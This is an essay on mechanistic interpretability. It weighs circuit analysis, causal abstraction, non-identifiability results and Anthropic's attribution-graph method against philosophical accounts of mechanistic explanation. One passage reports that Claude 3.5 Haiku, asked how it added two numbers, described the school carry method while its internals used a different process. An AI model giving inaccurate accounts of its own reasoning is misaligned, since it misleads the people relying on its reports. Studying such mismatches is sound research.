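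In *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance, replacing the removed activations with their averages.

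The circuits that remained were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, and each part of the circuit has a job that can be described in a few words. A neuron in the first layer detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the answer.

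Separability required much more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of equal ability. At a given size, sparser weights made the circuits easier to understand but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers couldn't keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

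These experiments show that a transformer *can* do simple tasks with nearly separate parts. They are weak evidence about ordinary models, which were not pushed toward such separation during training. If anything, the drawbacks of separation suggest that ordinary models benefit considerably from sharing their components.

Sparse weights don't guarantee near-decomposability either. If each unit connects to only a few others, chosen at random, the network has few connections but no groups of units that connect mainly to one another. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, sparser weights increased the overlap even between circuits for entirely different tasks. To find out whether the quotation-mark circuit is nearly independent of the rest of its model, researchers would have to ablate it and measure how much performance drops on the other 19 tasks.

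## When does a model of a network describe its actual mechanism?

Circuit research often proposes an algorithm, such as "find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output the other". An algorithm can give the same answers as a network and still be a false account of how the network reaches them. Craver makes a similar point with a slide rule in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006). A slide rule multiplies two numbers correctly by adding lengths on sticks marked with logarithmic scales, but most people don't multiply that way.

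### Fitting the outputs and explaining them

Craver calls a model *phenomenally adequate* when its outputs match those of the target system closely enough for the modeller's purpose. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted where the planets would appear in the night sky, but its system of circles does not explain why they move. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical impulse in the squid's giant nerve fibre. People can use these equations to derive many electrical features of neurons in many species, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that the equations did not explain the impulse. On Craver's account, an explanation emerged only as later researchers discovered the underlying mechanism.

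Craver wants more than accurate predictions because someone who knows the mechanism can also tell when the usual pattern will break down. He cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube. When Povinelli put a trap in the floor of the tube, three of seven chimpanzees learned to insert the stick from the side farther from the peanut. They kept doing this after he turned the tube over, which made the trap harmless. Similarly, the rule "discard the name that occurs twice" fits the original two-name sentences but gives no answer when both names occur twice.

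In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver turned this contrast into a requirement, in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*. They call it the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M. A model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if

1. its variables correspond to components, activities, properties and organizational features of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon, and
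2. the dependencies among its variables, including any equations, correspond to causal relations among those components.

The Haken–Kelso–Bunz model describes what happens when a person wags both index fingers out of step, faster and faster, until they suddenly slip into step. The model captures this switch well, but its variables are the speed of the fingers and the timing between them, and neither represents a part of the nervous system.

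Wang and colleagues' formula for GPT-2 small's margin on the two-name task better meets Kaplan and Craver's conditions. Each of its variables stands for a signal that the S-inhibition heads transmit, and the researchers had altered both signals to measure their effects. A formula that predicted the margin equally well from sentence length would meet neither condition.

In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (2015), Lauren Ross objects to the 3M requirement. Ross reads Kaplan and Craver as holding that all explanations in neuroscience are mechanistic. She analyses a mathematical model that seems to explain without fitting their framework, and classes it as what Robert Batterman calls a minimal model. Such a model explains why systems that differ in their details behave alike, by showing that the details make no difference. Interpretability raises similar questions, such as why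 Pythia models of very different sizes learn much the same procedure for choosing between names. The objection limits the scope of 3M, but it doesn't exempt claims about how one particular network works.

### From how-possibly to how-actually

Models that aim to explain can still fail, and Craver places them on a scale. A *how-possibly* model is a loosely constrained conjecture about parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon. His example is a simulation of vision in the programming language LISP, whose author need not think that the brain carries out LISP's basic operations. A *how-plausibly* model is consistent with known facts about the system's parts, activities and organization. A *how-actually* model describes the real ones.

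This scale is separate from the one that runs from a mechanism sketch to a complete description. A how-possibly model may be detailed and still wrong throughout, whereas a sketch may be accurate in what it includes. Craver also warns that words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" can hide a gap by naming an activity without describing it. Writing that a head "encodes position" is harmless if one adds, as Wang and colleagues do, that nobody yet knows exactly how.

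How-possibly models can be useful even if they don't describe the actual mechanism. In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) treat language models as how-possibly explanations of human language. If a network learns a grammatical pattern without built-in rules for it, that counts against the claim that no learner could do so, even if children learn the pattern in some other way. They require a how-actually model to take the same kind of input as people, broadly predict what people do, and correspond in its internal structure to the brain's mechanisms at a suitable level of abstraction. They conclude that current models don't meet these requirements.

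The last condition is hard to check in a brain. When the target is itself a neural network, researchers can check it directly.

### Causal abstraction

Kaplan and Craver leave open how to test whether a variable corresponds to a part. Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed a way to test this in neural networks, based on a theory called *causal abstraction*. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) adapts the theory's main definitions.

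The researcher starts with an algorithm, written as a set of variables that depend on one another, and an *alignment map*. The map pairs each variable $A_j$ with a group of neurons $V_j$, and translates activations of that group into values of the variable. For a yes-or-no variable, it might translate activations above 0.5 as "yes" and the rest as "no". The researcher then performs *interchange interventions*, which are activation patches with a prediction attached:

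1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations of $V_j$.
2. Run it on another input, the base, but insert the recorded activations into $V_j$.
3. Run the algorithm on the base, but give $A_j$ the value it has on the source.
4. Compare the two outputs.

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of all pairs of base $b$ and source $s$ on which the outputs agree:

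$$\mathrm{IIA}(A_j)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{b}\sum_{s}\mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathrm{algorithm}(b;\,A_j\leftarrow s)=\mathrm{network}(b;\,V_j\leftarrow s)\,\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible inputs, and the bracket equals 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 means every swap has the effect the algorithm predicts.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. One researcher thinks it adds $x$ and $y$ first, so the algorithm has one intermediate variable, $S = x + y$. Another thinks it starts with $T = y + z$. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 6, 9) as the source input. The output on the base input is 6. If the first researcher is right, replacing the base value of $S$ with its source value, 10, should change the output to 10 + 3 = 13. If the second is right, replacing the base value of $T$ with its source value, 15, should change the output to 1 + 15 = 16.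 The table shows the results of these replacements in three networks that all add perfectly.

| Network | What its hidden neurons hold | Neurons paired with $S$ | Output (13 predicted) | Neurons paired with $T$ | Output (16 predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x+y$; $z$ | first | 13 | second | 12 |
| B | $x$; $y+z$ | first | 9 | second | 16 |
| C | $x$; $y$; $z$ | first and second | 13 | second and third | 16 |

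Networks A and B give the same outputs, but interchange interventions distinguish them. No other pairing for $S$ would work in network B, because $x + y$ cannot be calculated from $x$ and $y + z$. If the inputs are only 0s and 1s, pairing $S$ with the first neuron of B still gives the predicted output for 32 of the 64 pairs of base and source, but only because $y$ is the same in both inputs of those pairs. The score of 50% therefore does not mean that B half follows the algorithm.

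Network C passes both tests. Its output neuron adds three numbers at once, so no neuron holds $x + y$ or $y + z$. The alignment map adds $x$ and $y$ when it translates two activations into one value of $S$.

The alignment map corresponds to Kaplan and Craver's first condition, and the interchange interventions correspond to their second. But the first condition requires a component of the mechanism, while the map can include any group of neurons. The first two neurons of C have separate inputs and separate effects, and only the researcher's map groups them together. Kaplan and Craver could therefore reject both algorithms as accounts of C, even though both have perfect scores.

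### Many explanations for one small network

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the observations and modelling assumptions would together determine its value. Méloux and colleagues asked whether interpretability researchers' own standards similarly determine a single explanation. They point out that researchers write as if the standards do, with phrases such as "the curve circuit" and "discover the circuit".

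To find out, they trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. They tested both usual strategies. Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret its parts, as Wang and colleagues did. Others start with an algorithm and search the network for neurons that align with it.

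| What they looked for | Standard | Found in the XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| circuits | gives the right answer on its own | 85 |
| interpretations of a circuit | a logic gate for every neuron, consistent with its activations | 535.8 per circuit on average |
| alignments of two candidate algorithms | interchange intervention accuracy of 1 | 159, including some for each algorithm |

That makes more than 45,000 explanations of one very small network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment.

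Training a network to compute several logic gates at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Training it to a much lower error only modestly reduced the number of aligned algorithms. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These counts overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues publish full lists for a second XOR network, where four of 56 candidate formulas align perfectly. Two of the four are "A or B, and not both" and "not (both, or neither)". They align with the same two neurons, one separating "both" from everything else and the other separating "neither" from everything else. They differ only in which state of each neuron they call 1. The other two formulas use the same distinctions and add a step that changes nothing.

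Many of the circuit interpretations have a similar origin. Méloux and colleagues list 24 for a single circuit. Half of them treat one first-layer neuron as a NAND gate, which is on unless both inputs are on, and the other half treat it as a NOR gate, which is on only if neither input is on. The two readings use different activation cut-offs, which together imply that the neuron's activation is high when no input is on, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. The neuron therefore roughly counts its active inputs. Both labels result from reducing its three activation levels to two, and the better description implies them both.

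Some of the variety reflects real duplication in the network, which mechanists already have a way to handle. Two neurons in the second XOR network both signal whether any input is on, so an algorithm can align with either. A good account includes both, just as an account of how the body filters blood includes both kidneys. The 85 circuits only had to give the right answers with the rest of the network removed. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, which compares the circuit with the full network after the same parts are disabled in both, would probably exclude circuits that leave out a working duplicate.

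Méloux and colleagues did not apply that criterion, so nobody knows how many of the 85 would remain. Their main finding, that more than one explanation can meet the standards they tested, still holds. A researcher who stops at the first success cannot know what a different search would have found.

### Explanations of untrained networks

The tests also give positive results where there should be little to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a dead fish in which brain imagers had found apparent activity. The researchers ran 300 film reviews through a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe trained on the activations predicted this better than chance.

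A network with random weights has learned nothing about film reviews, but it still turns different words into different vectors. A probe trained on those vectors can therefore learn which ones tend to go with praise. A careless researcher would attribute the probe's ability to the network.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues collect similar results for many other methods. Saliency maps can look just as plausible after a network's weights are randomized, and sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers. The group also cites a 2025 proof by Denis Sutter and colleagues that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations of random networks. Network C suggests how this could happen. If the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex, it can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

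As a remedy, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues propose running the same method on many random copies of the network. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the scores on $B$ random copies, the chance of doing this well by accident is about

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

One study compared probes on BERT with probes on 20 random copies. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer has to beat every copy to reach the usual 5% threshold. The small number of copies may therefore partly explain the sentiment result, especially as the later layers showed a clear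 upward trend.

Even a random network has a mechanism for whatever it does, because its neurons are organized parts that affect one another. Some of Méloux and colleagues' untrained networks happened to compute a logic gate, and it is reasonable to explain how they did it. But it is a mistake to credit a network with an ability it doesn't have, or to treat a test as evidence for a particular mechanism when the test would have succeeded without that mechanism and so is not severe in Mayo's sense.

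### Must there be one right description?

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether the lack of a unique explanation matters. Several explanations may serve equally well if the goal is only to predict and control a network. They compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

In the *Dead Salmons* paper, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues deny that a network has a single correct explanation. On their view, researchers must first choose which questions an explanation should answer, what forms it may take, and how to measure its errors. After that, the best explanation is an objective matter, though there may be more than one.

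Mechanists can accept most of this, which resembles Craver's perspectivalism. But they can't accept usefulness as the only standard, because Ptolemy's astronomy was useful.

Rival explanations of a network also differ from the usual rival theories in science. Two models of a brain typically differ on something nobody has measured, such as what certain cells are doing, but researchers can see every activation in a small network. If two explanations of the network predict different results for some intervention, a researcher can carry it out and reject at least one of them. If they predict the same result for every possible intervention, it is hard to see what substantive difference remains between them.

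For network C, "$x + y$, then $z$" and "$x$, then $y + z$" both correctly describe what happens when one swaps the relevant neurons. Both are wrong if they mean that the network computes one sum before the other. "The output neuron adds all three at once" accounts for both sets of results without positing a sum that the network doesn't hold. A slightly finer description often replaces competing coarse ones in this way, as it does for the neuron that counts its inputs.

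This way of settling disputes has limits. The most detailed description is the network itself, which is unique, but nobody understands it. For a less detailed description to be unique, researchers have to add constraints and justify them. A preference for simplicity isn't enough, since Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. Researchers also can't try every intervention on a large network, so they will miss some differences between rival explanations.

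In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks share an algorithm, without stating what that algorithm is. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To test whether two networks share an algorithm, researchers make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an algorithm, each should be closer about half the time, and the score, called congruity, is close to 1. If a network is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

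They first tried the method on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

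On the two-name task, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier reports that the families use different circuits. Sun and Toneva infer that, for this task, interpreting Pythia-160M is enough to understand a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters.

That inference seems sound as far as the general procedure goes, and the test with known answers gives good reason to trust the score. But the variants depend on a circuit that someone has already found, and a different circuit would give different variants. Some pairs across the two families also scored higher than expected, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain. A shared algorithm at this level of detail may hide differences in the signals, like those that Franco and colleagues found between prompts.

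### Can interpretability still aim at the actual mechanism?

The strongest claim that networks have one true explanation comes from Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they define the field as the search for explanations that are

- *model-level*, meaning about the network itself and not the software around it, such as tools it can call;
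- *ontic*, meaning that they cite things that really exist in the network;
- *causal-mechanistic*, meaning that they trace a continuous causal chain from input to output; and
- *falsifiable*.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a network that has learned to generalize contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, made up of its computations over the representations it has learned. They call this the *ur-explanation* and argue that it is unique. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate states match the network's activations at each layer. For example, a slide rule is only behaviourally faithful to a person doing multiplication.

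The same paper says that explanations depend on the interpreter's concepts and purposes, and it quotes a remark that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". Both claims are consistent with a unique ur-explanation if people's explanations are approximations to it, chosen for different uses.

Non-identifiability is compatible with the ontic requirement, because it limits only what tests can distinguish, and a run of a network has one definite set of causes and effects whatever anyone can infer. It is a bigger problem for the claim that the ur-explanation is unique. Méloux and colleagues required each neuron's logic gate to be consistent with the activations that feed into it, which comes close to explanatory faithfulness, and found hundreds of ways to assign gates to a single circuit that met this requirement. If there is one ur-explanation at the level of algorithms,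 matching intermediate states does not identify it. If the ur-explanation is simply the complete causal process, it is unique but no more intelligible than the file of weights.

Falsifiability is the requirement most at risk. If researchers may use any alignment map, almost no algorithm can fail, so a perfect score is not evidence for the algorithm. They can make failure possible again by fixing the permitted maps in advance and testing them on copies of the network with random weights. If each variable must correspond to a single neuron, for example, then "it adds $x$ and $y$ first" is true of network A and false of B and C. But this rule is too strict for networks with superposition, where one feature is spread over many neurons. Allowing any direction in activation space would admit such features, but it would also readmit $x + y$ in network C, because swapping activations along the right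 direction there gives the predicted 13.

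## Do replacement models show how a network works, or only how it could?

Causal abstraction tests an algorithm that somebody has already thought of, but for most of what a large language model does, nobody has an algorithm to propose. Some researchers therefore train a second, more interpretable network, called a *replacement model*, to imitate parts of the first, and look for mechanisms in the imitation. Anthropic published the best-known version in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

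### Building the substitute

Replacement models are built from *transcoders*. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses only a few active features at a time, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. An MLP's nonlinear functions make it hard to measure how much a feature before the block contributes to one after it. Because a transcoder replaces the block's whole calculation, researchers can trace influence between features without going through the neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced this kind of circuit analysis on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and reported that transcoders were at least as sparse, accurate and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

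Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Let $x^\ell$ be the stream that enters the MLP at layer ℓ. The features' activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^\ell\big),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

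JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training minimizes

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat y^\ell-y^\ell\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_\ell\sum_i\tanh\big(c\,\lVert d_i^\ell\rVert\,a_i^\ell\big)$$

Here $y^\ell$ is the real MLP output, and $d_i^\ell$ is the concatenation of all the vectors that feature $i$ writes. The objective resembles a sparse autoencoder's, with λ again setting the balance between error and sparsity. But tanh levels off at 1, so the second term approximates the number of active features, and $c$ controls how quickly it levels off. Neither term measures how the original MLP computes its output from its input.

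The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer research model and for Haiku. The largest one for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each token, and its normalized error in reconstructing the MLP outputs was about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token, and its error was about 21.7%.

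A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of every MLP and keeps the original attention layers. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model ranked the same next token first as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers kept only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so easy cases do not inflate the figure. Errors accumulate because each layer of the replacement receives slightly wrong inputs from earlier layers.

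The replacement model gives a different answer from the original half the time, so it is a poor guide to any particular answer. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore build a *local replacement model*. They add an *error term* at every layer and token position, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's. They also fix the attention patterns and layer-normalisation denominators at the values they had when the original ran on that prompt. The local replacement model then matches the original's outputs and activations exactly.

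This match is not evidence for the substitute, because it would hold for any transcoder, however bad. The error terms resemble labelled blanks in a mechanism sketch. They record where something is missing and how large it is, but not what it does.

### From the substitute to a graph

With attention and normalisation fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts. An *attribution graph* displays these sums for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

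$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every path from the vectors that $s$ writes to the vector that $t$ reads. Some paths run straight along the residual stream, and others pass through attention heads. The weights of the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers take the absolute value of each weight, rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and collect the results in a matrix $N$. The influence of one node on another over paths of every length is then

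$$B=N+N^2+N^3+\cdots=(I-N)^{-1}-I$$

They keep the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which usually removes about nine nodes in ten, and then thin out the edges in a similar way. They also group by hand features with similar roles into "supernodes", which appear as single boxes in the published diagrams.

The same calculation measures how much of the influence on an output comes from error terms. Suppose an output receives 3 from a feature and 1 from an error term, and the feature receives 2 from a token and 2 from another error term. Three-quarters of the influence on the output comes through the feature, and half of that comes from the token. The token therefore accounts for 37.5% of the influence, and the error terms account for the other 62.5%.

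Ameisen and colleagues call the tokens' share the replacement score. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the score was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for a set of transcoders trained separately for each layer. Even in the better graph, nearly two-fifths of the influence on the answer starts in error terms. The problem is worse on other prompts, such as a request for malware disguised with scrambled capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused.

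### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku answers 95 when given "calc: 36+59=". The graph begins with features for the two numbers. Some respond to the last digit, some to the exact number and others to its rough size. Their influence then splits into separate paths.

On one path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Ameisen and colleagues call this a lookup-table feature. It feeds features for "the sum ends in 5". On another path, features for rough size feed a lookup-table feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and that feature feeds one for "the sum is near 92". The two paths combine in features for sums that end in 95, which raise the score of the answer.

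The intermediate lookup step has a mathematical reason. A feature compares a sum of contributions from its inputs with a threshold. If $T(m,n)$ is the amount by which the total for $m+n$ exceeds the threshold, then

$$T(1,4)+T(2,3)=T(1,3)+T(2,4)$$

because each number contributes the same amount on both sides. A feature that is active on 1+4 and on 2+3 must therefore be active on 1+3 or on 2+4 as well. No single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The same limit applies to the neurons in Haiku's own MLPs, so Haiku also needs some intermediate step. It doesn't follow that Haiku's intermediate step is the one in the substitute.

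The researchers tested the graph by intervening on Haiku itself. They set groups of features to the negative of their usual values and observed the effects on other features and the answer.

| Features they suppressed | Effect on Haiku |
|---|---|
| first number ends in 6 | the last-digit path weakens, the rough-size path mostly survives, and the answer becomes 98 |
| second number ends in 9 | the same path weakens, and the answer becomes 91 |
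| rough size of either number | the rough-size path weakens, and the last-digit path survives |
| lookup table for 6 and 9 | the answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| sum ends in 95 | the answers spread over a wider range |

These results are good evidence that Haiku handles the last digit and the size of the sum separately, but weaker evidence for the finer details of how it does so. If Haiku answered 98 because it added 9 to 9, then suppressing the 9 should have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers.

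Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the case by finding the same lookup-table feature active in an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Haiku's prediction changed to 1998. Nobody had designed the addition graph to account for citations, so the experiment could easily have failed.

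When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added the numbers, it gave the school method: 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for that conversation had the same features as before. They suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. Like Craver's slide rule, the method Haiku described gives the right answer by a different process from the one it is meant to explain.

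### Parts of the substitute and parts of the network

Under Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement, the features in a graph would have to correspond to components of Haiku. A cross-layer feature as a whole does not, because no single component of Haiku reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to all the later ones. The vectors that the feature reads and writes are directions in Haiku's residual stream, so they do pick out possible states of Haiku, but the calculation that connects them belongs to the transcoder. The transcoder's imitation of Haiku therefore supports, on its own, only a how-possibly explanation.

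Lindsey and colleagues call the graphs hypotheses about the underlying model, and intervene on the original model to confirm them. How much an intervention confirms depends on how they carry it out. They change a feature's activation, calculate how this would change the transcoder's predicted MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers, and apply that change to the original model. Later layers then run as usual, except that the attention patterns stay fixed.

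Some of the agreement between a graph's predictions and experiments on the original model is almost guaranteed. The edge from feature A to feature B depends only on what A writes and B reads, so if an experimenter adds what A writes to the original model's residual stream, with attention fixed, B will almost certainly respond as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues point this out themselves. If the graph has A exciting B and B exciting C, only the effects on C and on the answer are a real test.

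Another weakness is that the interventions often set a feature's activation to a negative value. Activations are never negative in an ordinary run, so this violates the Matching condition, which requires activity in the normal range. The researchers often need such values to change the answer at all, and they suspect that each intervention captures only part of the mechanism. They also usually report the range of layers that gives the largest effect, which makes success more likely.

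Swapping the features for one U.S. state with those for another is a better test. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph has an intermediate step for Texas. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found on a matching prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This resembles an interchange intervention, and a wrong account would probably have failed it. The graph also contains a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step route is only part of the mechanism.

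More systematic tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. They also disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew from layer to layer. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

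Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out the mechanisms that produce them. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show the match between the two Aunts that directs attention there. It therefore omits the induction circuit, one of the best-established mechanisms in language models. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier methods did better on this case.

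Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published cases as "existence proofs" that certain mechanisms operate in certain contexts. This claim is defensible, but it gives no estimate of how often Haiku uses those mechanisms.

### The right outputs by a different computation

Nothing guarantees that a transcoder uses the same mechanism as the MLP it imitates. When it does not, Anthropic's researchers call it *mechanistically unfaithful*. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example, which he labels preliminary. The network to imitate takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

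$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these neurons. When Olah repeated one input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, so that it made up about 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that responds to $p$ as a whole and outputs $p$ as a whole. This lets it represent $p$ with one active feature instead of three. The transcoder has therefore memorized $p$, although the original network does nothing special with it.

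A simplified version shows the problem. Suppose the new feature writes $(1,1,1)$ with strength $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ and no other feature is active near $p$. On $p$ the strength is 1, and the transcoder's output is correct. If the first number falls to 0.9, the original returns (0.9, 1, 1), while the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). An attribution graph for $p$ would show each output depending on all three inputs, but in the original each output depends on only one.

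Olah thinks this problem is limited because a transcoder has to match the real network after every layer. Two sorting algorithms that agreed on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. This argument is weaker for cross-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML 2026, describes a case in which the intermediate states match perfectly but the mechanism differs. An earlier post on the forum LessWrong gives the details.

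The network in this case has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and must decide whether $a$ differs from $b$ *and* $c$ differs from $d$. The researchers set its weights by hand, so they know the mechanism. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one, $i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

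A cross-layer transcoder learned to reproduce both layers' outputs on all 16 inputs, but it replaced the two-step computation with a lookup table. It used eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them detect the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and each writes both the first layer's values and the final answer.

The input (1, −1, 1, −1) makes $e$, $g$ and $i$ all 1. Deleting $e$ before the second layer runs changes the original's result to $i = 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, but the substitute's first-layer feature still writes $i = 1$.

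Ordinary validation would probably not reveal the missing step. If an experimenter suppressed the lookup feature in the original network, $i$ would fall, as the graph predicts, because the intervention would also remove the first-layer values on which $i$ depends. To discover the missing step, the experimenter would have to alter $e$, which the graph does not list as a cause of $i$. Intervening on the parts in a graph can confirm that those parts matter, but it is a poor way to find steps the graph omits.

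The training objective rewards this shortcut. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to one layer. Writing another vector of length 1 to the next layer raises the length of its concatenated output from 1 to √2, or about 1.41. Adding a separate feature in the next layer would instead bring the total to 2. Spreading one feature's output over several layers therefore incurs a smaller penalty than adding a feature for an intermediate step.

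The forum post reports signs of the same effect in real language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders trained for each layer had similar numbers throughout. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, the first two layers made nearly all the contribution to the answer in cross-layer graphs. The researchers call this evidence indirect because nobody knows the true circuits of these models.

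Ameisen and colleagues had already found a mild case of this. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at layer 1. Collapsing the chain makes the graph far easier to read and is harmless if the layers only amplify one signal. But Copenhagen and Denmark features also seemed to reinforce each other across those layers, and the cross-layer graph omits this interaction.

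### Repairs and replications

Olah proposes a repair based on the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the three repeated numbers in his example, the original's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the memorizing feature in the simplified version has 1s everywhere. *Jacobian matching* adds a penalty for the difference:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{transcoder}}\rVert_F^2$$

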